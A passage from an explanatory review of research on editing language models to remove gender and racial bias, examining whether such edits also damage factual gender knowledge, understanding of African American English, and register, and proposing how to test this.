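In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) explicitly tried to protect knowledge of gender, so that a language model would not assume that a salesperson is a man but would still know that a king is. They collected activations for sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because", filling the subject with 219 professions and 13 pairs of gendered words such as "king" and "queen". They then edited the weights of several layers with a version of LEACE that erases a direction associated with stereotypes unless it is also strongly associated with factual gender.

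However, the two kinds of gender information overlapped. In the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B, the method erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotyped gender, but also 54 to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

To measure the effect on the output, Limisiewicz and colleagues subtracted the probability of "she" as the next word from the probability of "he". They then estimated how strongly this difference depended on human ratings of each word's stereotyped and factual gender. In the table, a value of 0 would mean the difference did not depend on the ratings. An ideal edit would bring the stereotype value to 0 and leave the factual value unchanged.

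| Model | Edit | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 |
| | Without protection | 0.118 | 0.171 |
| | With protection | 0.128 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| | Without protection | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| | With protection | 0.119 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| | Without protection | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| | With protection | 0.140 | 0.209 |

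Protection preserved more factual gender in all three models, but it also left more of the stereotype. Dividing the factual effect by the stereotype effect gives one measure of how selective the edit was. With protection, this ratio rose from 1.62 to 1.73 in Llama 2 13B, hardly changed in Llama 2 7B, and fell from 1.87 to 1.49 in Llama 3 8B. Much of the apparent benefit of protection may therefore come from weakening the edit. Erasing 99% of the covariance with stereotypes in Llama 2 13B only halved their effect on the output, so measurements at the edited layers greatly overstated the reduction.

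Both effects could also shrink because the model becomes less likely to write any pronoun. If the probabilities of "he" and "she" fell from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.1, the difference would halve even though "he" remained three times as likely. *GKnow* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons associated with gender in an Olmo model made pronouns less likely and unexpected words, such as verbs, more likely. Limisiewicz and colleagues found little change in their models' general ability to predict text, with perplexity rising from 19.68 to 19.90 in Llama 2 13B, but this measure might not reveal a change that mainly affects pronouns.

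Editing a translation model made its Czech translations rely less on stereotypes but, as a side effect, widened the gap between its scores for male and female characters from 2.1 to 14.6 points. Protecting more of the factual information reduced this gap to 7.2 points but also undid about half of the reduction in stereotyping.

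## Whether dialect and register survive the removal of bias

The edits in the previous section targeted bias triggered by names, stated race or gendered words. Dialect is a harder case because the words that trigger the bias also carry the meaning of the text. Changing the name on a résumé leaves the applicant's claims intact, but replacing the habitual "be" in a cover letter, which marks a repeated action, may change how often the applicant claims to have done something.

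### Bias triggered by dialect

The best-known evidence of dialect bias comes from matched-guise experiments. Psychologists developed the method for human listeners, who hear one person speak in two languages or dialects and judge what they think are two speakers. In 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues applied it to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, paired them with versions in Standard American English, and compared what models inferred about the writers' personality, employability and criminality. Prejudice against the dialect persisted even in models whose training had reduced overt racial bias.

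More recent models have the same problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both dialects with the same content. The table shows how much more or less often they answered "yes" for the African American English version.

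| Judgement | Average difference | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

Register may explain some of the difference in professional tone. Törnberg's rewriting rules included "gon'" for the future and endings such as "-in'", which are casual spellings in many varieties of English. Törnberg argues that the penalty has no linguistic basis. That is true of grammar such as habitual "be", but a model could correctly classify "workin'" as casual. The difference in perceived intelligence is much harder to justify by register.

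Names had the opposite effect on hiring. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the kind of bias that is easiest to audit. Karvonen and Marks also found that hiring models favoured Black candidates, and their edit removed that bias.

Removing the race direction could worsen a model's bias against dialect. Suppose a letter in African American English activates that direction, which adds 3 points to hireability, and separately triggers a 34-point penalty, giving the observed total of −31. Removing the direction would take away the 3 points and widen the gap to −34. This only illustrates the risk, because the 3 and the −31 come from different texts, but an edit tested on names may not reduce bias against dialect grammar.

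Bias can also affect how a model classifies tone. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they took reference labels only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in African American English. The models' predictions and the labels from annotators outside the community were both more strongly associated with profanity than the fluent annotators' labels were. If the outside annotators had supplied the reference labels, some of the classifiers' biased predictions would have been counted as correct.

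### Understanding the dialect before any edit

Models are also worse at solving problems written in African American English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested models on reasoning problems that speakers of the dialect had rewritten from Standard American English. The change of dialect lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points. Other changes, such as swapped letters and random capitals, lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

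In nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, a linear classifier could tell the two dialects in Yang's matched problems apart at least 99% of the time from the activation at which the model gave its answer. This shows that information about dialect can reach the point where a model makes a decision, although the classifier may have relied partly on register. Earlier probes often failed on tweets.

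Of the meaning-preserving changes, the switch to African American English left the last layer's activations most similar to those for the original text but reduced accuracy the most. A developer therefore can't assume that comprehension is intact just because an edit barely changed the activations.

If an edit damages a model's understanding of a dialect, further training on standard text may also do little to restore it. Yang compared the weight updates that different texts would produce in training. Two versions of the same problem in different dialects produced updates with an average cosine of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in Standard American English. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters had about the same effect as changing the dialect (0.36).

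### Steering towards the dialect

The most relevant intervention on dialect strengthens it instead of removing a bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a method for making models continue a text in its original dialect. The researchers computed a dialect direction at each layer from tweets in the dialect and their standard English translations. To choose which layers to modify, they added noise to dialect words such as "finna", restored the original activations one layer at a time, and picked the four layers where restoration most increased the model's preference for a continuation in the dialect. They then added the dialect direction at those layers while the model ran, with more weight on the layers where restoration had the largest effect.

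The main test used 2,000 tweets and their translations, each split into a beginning and a continuation. Each model read a beginning and chose between continuations in the two dialects.

| Model | Chooses the dialect after a dialect beginning | Chooses the standard after a standard beginning | Change in perplexity of standard text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% to 58.3% | 89.1% to 88.7% | +4.5% |
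| Phi-3 | 32.6% to 56.9% | 79.7% to 78.2% | +19.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% to 50.1% | 88.6% to 88.4% | +2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8% to 66.2% | 75.5% to 72.6% | +0.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 42.9% to 61.0% | 82.9% to 83.3% | +0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% to 65.4% | 88.6% to 87.7% | +1.3% |

Steering raised the rate of choices that matched the dialect by 18 to 24 points and kept the rate of choices that matched Standard American English within 3 points of the original. The best alternative, fine-tuning on matched continuations, raised dialect choices by only 6 to 12 points. Steering also lowered every model's perplexity on real text in African American English by 3.5 to 13.3%. Scores on samples of general-knowledge and mathematics questions changed by at most 2.5 points.

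The side effects were small partly because the researchers chose a steering strength for each model that avoided large ones. At the highest strength they tried, Phi-4 chose the dialect 70% of the time after a dialect beginning, but its standard choices fell from 89% to 68%. Perplexity rose from 26.5 to 45.2 for the standard and from 122 to 140 for African American English. Phi-3 showed a similar pattern. In the other four models, standard choices fell by at most about 5 percentage points.

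The changes from before to after steering are more meaningful than the percentages in the table. Even without steering, splitting the tweets at their midpoints raised Phi-4's dialect choices from 40% to 60%, a change as large as the effect of the edit. A poorly placed split can leave words missing or repeated where the beginning meets the mismatched continuation, and the model may reject the continuation for that reason. Comparing results before and after steering avoids most of this problem because both use the same splits.

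Three native speakers on the research team also compared continuations of 200 dialect openings without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered continuation a better match in 73.0% of cases and the original in 9.8%. They found the steered text more natural and flagged it as exaggerated in 5.1% of cases, compared with 35.2% for the original. This is good evidence that the steered models wrote the dialect better, though independent raters would make it stronger.

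Steering also made models more likely to give the same sentiment label to both versions of a tweet. In Phi-4, agreement rose from 74% to 86%. Agreement would also rise if a model's labels depended less on the text and it labelled more tweets "neutral", and the paper doesn't report whether the labels became more accurate.

### What steering implies about removal

The steering experiment supports the third and fourth premises for dialect, because changing the dialect reading changed what models wrote. But it added a dialect direction rather than removing a feature that causes group-linked bias, and it didn't test whether models judged speakers more fairly.

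The steering may have changed the dialect reading very little. According to the paper's formula, the vectors added at the four layers have a combined length of at most 1. The activations of the Qwen model described earlier were about 840 units long, so it is surprising that such a small addition could change about a fifth of the choices. The code may scale the direction in a way that the formula omits. If the formula is complete, a modest overlap between dialect and bias could matter a great deal. Removing 10 units along a bias direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the dialect direction would shift the dialect reading by one unit, as much as the strongest steering in the experiment.

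The experiment provides less evidence about register. The dialect direction may also encode some register, so steering may have made the models' writing more casual too. The speakers answered a single question about whether each continuation kept the writer's "dialect and style", so they could have preferred a more casual continuation even if its grammar was no closer to the dialect.

### Erasing "race" from tweets

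Research on concept erasure often uses DIAL, a benchmark of tweets with race labels, to test whether removing race leaves other attributes intact. Researchers erase race from a model's representation of each tweet and check whether a classifier can still predict the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user. This may test the removal of race only indirectly, because the people who wrote the tweets did not report their race. Simai and colleagues, whose non-linear method did well on DIAL, explain in their ethics statement that the race labels are proxies based on dialect.

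According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the tweets come from the TwitterAAE corpus, whose creators inferred demographics from users' locations and networks. Even if the labels depended only on location, a classifier without access to anything else would have to predict them from the tweet's words. Dialect is one of the strongest clues, along with topics and place names.

Successful erasure of race labels also has to hide dialect. Suppose "finna" appears in 5% of tweets labelled Black and 0.1% of those labelled white, and the two groups are equally large. A tweet containing "finna" then has a 98% chance of being labelled Black, so a representation that reveals nothing about the label can't reveal that the tweet contains the word.

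A perfect erasure score on DIAL would be a warning for the developer with the cover letters, because the representation might no longer distinguish "she be working" from "she is working". Sentiment accuracy could stay high despite this loss, since words such as "love" and "hate" are common to both dialects. The difference in sentiment predictions between the groups might also shrink simply because the classifier could no longer tell the dialects apart.

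### How separable related varieties are

Models can often lose one language without losing others. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that were much more active in one of ten languages than in the rest. Ablating the directions of a language's top two latents in Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1 models made them much worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on the others. The later results of Wong and colleagues agree with this.

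When Deng and colleagues ablated French latents in Gemma-2-2B, predictions of Japanese text hardly changed, but predictions of Spanish text became considerably worse at some layers. At six layers, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish. African American English and Standard American English are far more alike than French and Spanish, so they may well share more latents.

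Language latents also respond to the surrounding text. After a Spanish opening, the Spanish latent became more active on a French noun and, to a lesser extent, on a Korean one. A dialect latent might similarly be active on "applications" in "They be going through the applications", even though the word belongs to both dialects. Deleting the latent could then affect how the model processes the whole sentence.

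Deng and colleagues found that ablating two French latents together could harm French by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Spanish and Japanese, the combined effect was just the sum. A developer who tests latents one at a time might therefore underestimate how much removing several together would damage a dialect.

Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, trained Gemma-3-1B to translate between Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects of 25 cities. During training, they repeatedly used a probe to find the directions that distinguished the standard, and penalised the model for using them. Compared with ordinary training, this improved translations into the dialects by an average of 2.0 points, and by up to 4.9, on a measure of how closely the characters match a reference translation. It also made the model worse at writing the standard, so the method's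 effects on the dialects and the standard were entangled.

Across four models, dialect writing tended to be better when the activations for dialects pointed in directions closer to those for the standard variety, especially in the early and middle layers, so more separation is not always better. Elshabrawy and colleagues suggest that models need some overlap to transfer what they learned from the standard variety, and some separation to keep the dialects distinct.

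Many bias edits reduce the separation between groups. Affine editing, for example, gives two groups the same value along the bias direction. If a developer computed that direction from texts in two dialects, the edit would make the dialects' activations more alike, which is the opposite of what helped in Arabic. The edit could make the model's judgements fairer but its dialect writing worse. This is only a hypothesis, because the Arabic result comes from training one small model, and Arabic dialects differ more from standard Arabic than African American English does from standard English.

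### What changes when style changes

Small changes in style can alter how competent a writer seems. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to reply in 12 styles and used one of them, Qwen3-8B, to compare each reply with a reply written without a style instruction. Qwen3-8B rated the replies written to be concise as more expert than the neutral ones in 25.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This fits the axis from elaborate to terse writing described earlier.

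Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost expertise in Llama-3-8B by steering the model towards it while keeping the instruction to be concise. The replies seemed more expert than neutral ones 66% of the time, up from 28%, but the share that seemed more concise fell from 81% to 37%. Asking for both styles in the prompt gave 71% for expertise and 48% for conciseness. Some other pairs of styles did not conflict. For example, steering a polite reply towards efficiency made it seem both more efficient and more polite.

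These experiments suggest how editing a model to remove bias could create new unfairness, although none of them removed a feature. If the edit made the model write shorter letters for applicants who use African American English, an employer might see those applicants as less expert, even if the model scored everyone equally.

Formality can also change when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), models asked to make a text harder to read also tended to make it more formal. Llama-3.3-70B had an average error of 0.404 when asked for harder and more formal text, compared with 0.535 when asked for harder but less formal text.

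Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce these errors in a smaller Llama model. They measured the share of the total change in a text that was unintended. Before training, this share was 0.216 when a prompt moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.330 when it moved them in opposite directions. After training, the shares were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap nearly disappeared, mostly because the share rose for prompts that moved both attributes in the same direction. Training did reduce the overall error.

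An edit that removes bias could also change register. Shan and Mueller's best edits removed latents for technical language, but they did not measure the formality of the model's writing.

### A direct test

No published study appears to have removed a group-bias feature from a language model and then measured both dialect and register, though existing experiments suggest how to run such a study.

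The first requirement is a set of cover letters, each in four versions (casual and formal in each dialect), like the earlier committee sentences. Speakers of African American English should write the versions in that dialect, because dialect generated by rules tends to understate how differently models treat real speakers. None of these letters should be used to compute the bias direction.

The developer would compare the bias edit with random edits of equal size and with an edit that deliberately erases dialect, such as one fitted to DIAL. If the tests can't detect the damage from deliberate erasure, they are too weak to show that the bias edit is safe. Each version of the model would then go through the same measurements:

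- **Bias:** the difference in scores between the dialects, calculated separately for casual and formal letters. The developer should report both scores, since a gap can also close because the higher one falls.
- **Comprehension:** questions that depend on the dialect's grammar. After "She be telling people she eight", for example, the model has to say whether she does this regularly. Reasoning problems like Yang's would test understanding more generally.
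- **Dialect in the output:** the number of dialect features per hundred words when the model continues a letter. Dorn and colleagues describe ways to detect many of these features automatically, but their list includes profanity and slurs, which a cover letter should not need.
- **Formality in the output:** ratings of letters within each dialect.
- **Speakers' judgements:** blind comparisons by speakers from several regions who are not on the research team, with separate questions about dialect and formality.

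An automatic formality score would be a poor substitute for ratings. Chang and colleagues used one by Heylighen and Dewaele, which counts parts of speech as percentages of all words:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

"She is a nurse" has one noun, one article, one pronoun and one verb, so its formality score is (25 + 25 − 25 − 25 + 100)/2 = 50. African American English allows "She a nurse", which has no verb and scores 67. Under the formula, this difference in grammar would count as a large increase in formality. An edit that made the model insert "is" would then appear to make its writing more casual.

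### Three ways to close the same gap

The numbers below are invented. All three edits reduce the gap in scores from 12 points to 1.2, so a developer who measured only bias would consider them equally good.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | No edit | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, Standard American English | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Average score, African American English | 58 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
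| Picks out the dialect version of a letter (chance is 50%) | 98% | 98% | 55% | 97% |
| Correct answers about habitual "be" (chance is 50%) | 84% | 83% | 53% | 83% |
| Dialect features per hundred words | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Formality of the output, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Speakers who say it sounds like the same writer | 70% | 69% | 15% | 40% |

After Edit A, the model still understands and writes the dialect, and its letters are no more formal than before, which is what the developer wants. To conclude that these abilities are unchanged, the developer would need enough letters to keep the uncertainty within equivalence margins set in advance.

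Edit B closes the gap because the model no longer recognises the dialect. Its accuracy of 55% is consistent with recognising the dialect in one letter in ten and guessing on the rest (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55). If it still marked down every letter it recognised by 12 points, the average gap would be only 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 points, even though the prejudice would be as strong as before.

The developer could check this by asking the model to identify each letter's dialect several times, then calculating the gap separately for letters whose dialect it identifies reliably. The gap for those letters would be 12 points under Edit B and about 1.2 under Edit A. Telling the model which dialect a letter is in would be less reliable, because models can appear unprejudiced when the group is stated but still show prejudice when they have to infer it from grammar.

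It would also help to repeat Edit B while holding the dialect reading fixed, as described earlier. If the model's understanding of habitual "be" recovers and the 12-point gap returns, the original edit probably worked by hiding the dialect. If understanding recovers and the gap stays small, the bias was separable from the dialect, and the developer can use the new edit. If understanding doesn't recover, the model must depend on something else that the edit removed, perhaps at a later layer.

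Edit C reduces the bias and preserves the dialect but makes the letters stiffer. Comparing it with the random edits would show whether the stiffness is specific to removing bias. The developer should also check for the general shift in elaborateness described earlier.

Even Edit A keeps any faults the model already had. In the steering study, all six models favoured Standard American English before any edit, and speakers found 35.2% of the unsteered continuations exaggerated. An edit that preserved that behaviour would only have avoided further harm. Using more of the dialect would not always be an improvement, because Black users want to choose when a model writes in African American English. For example, an applicant may speak the dialect at home and still want a cover letter in Standard American English.
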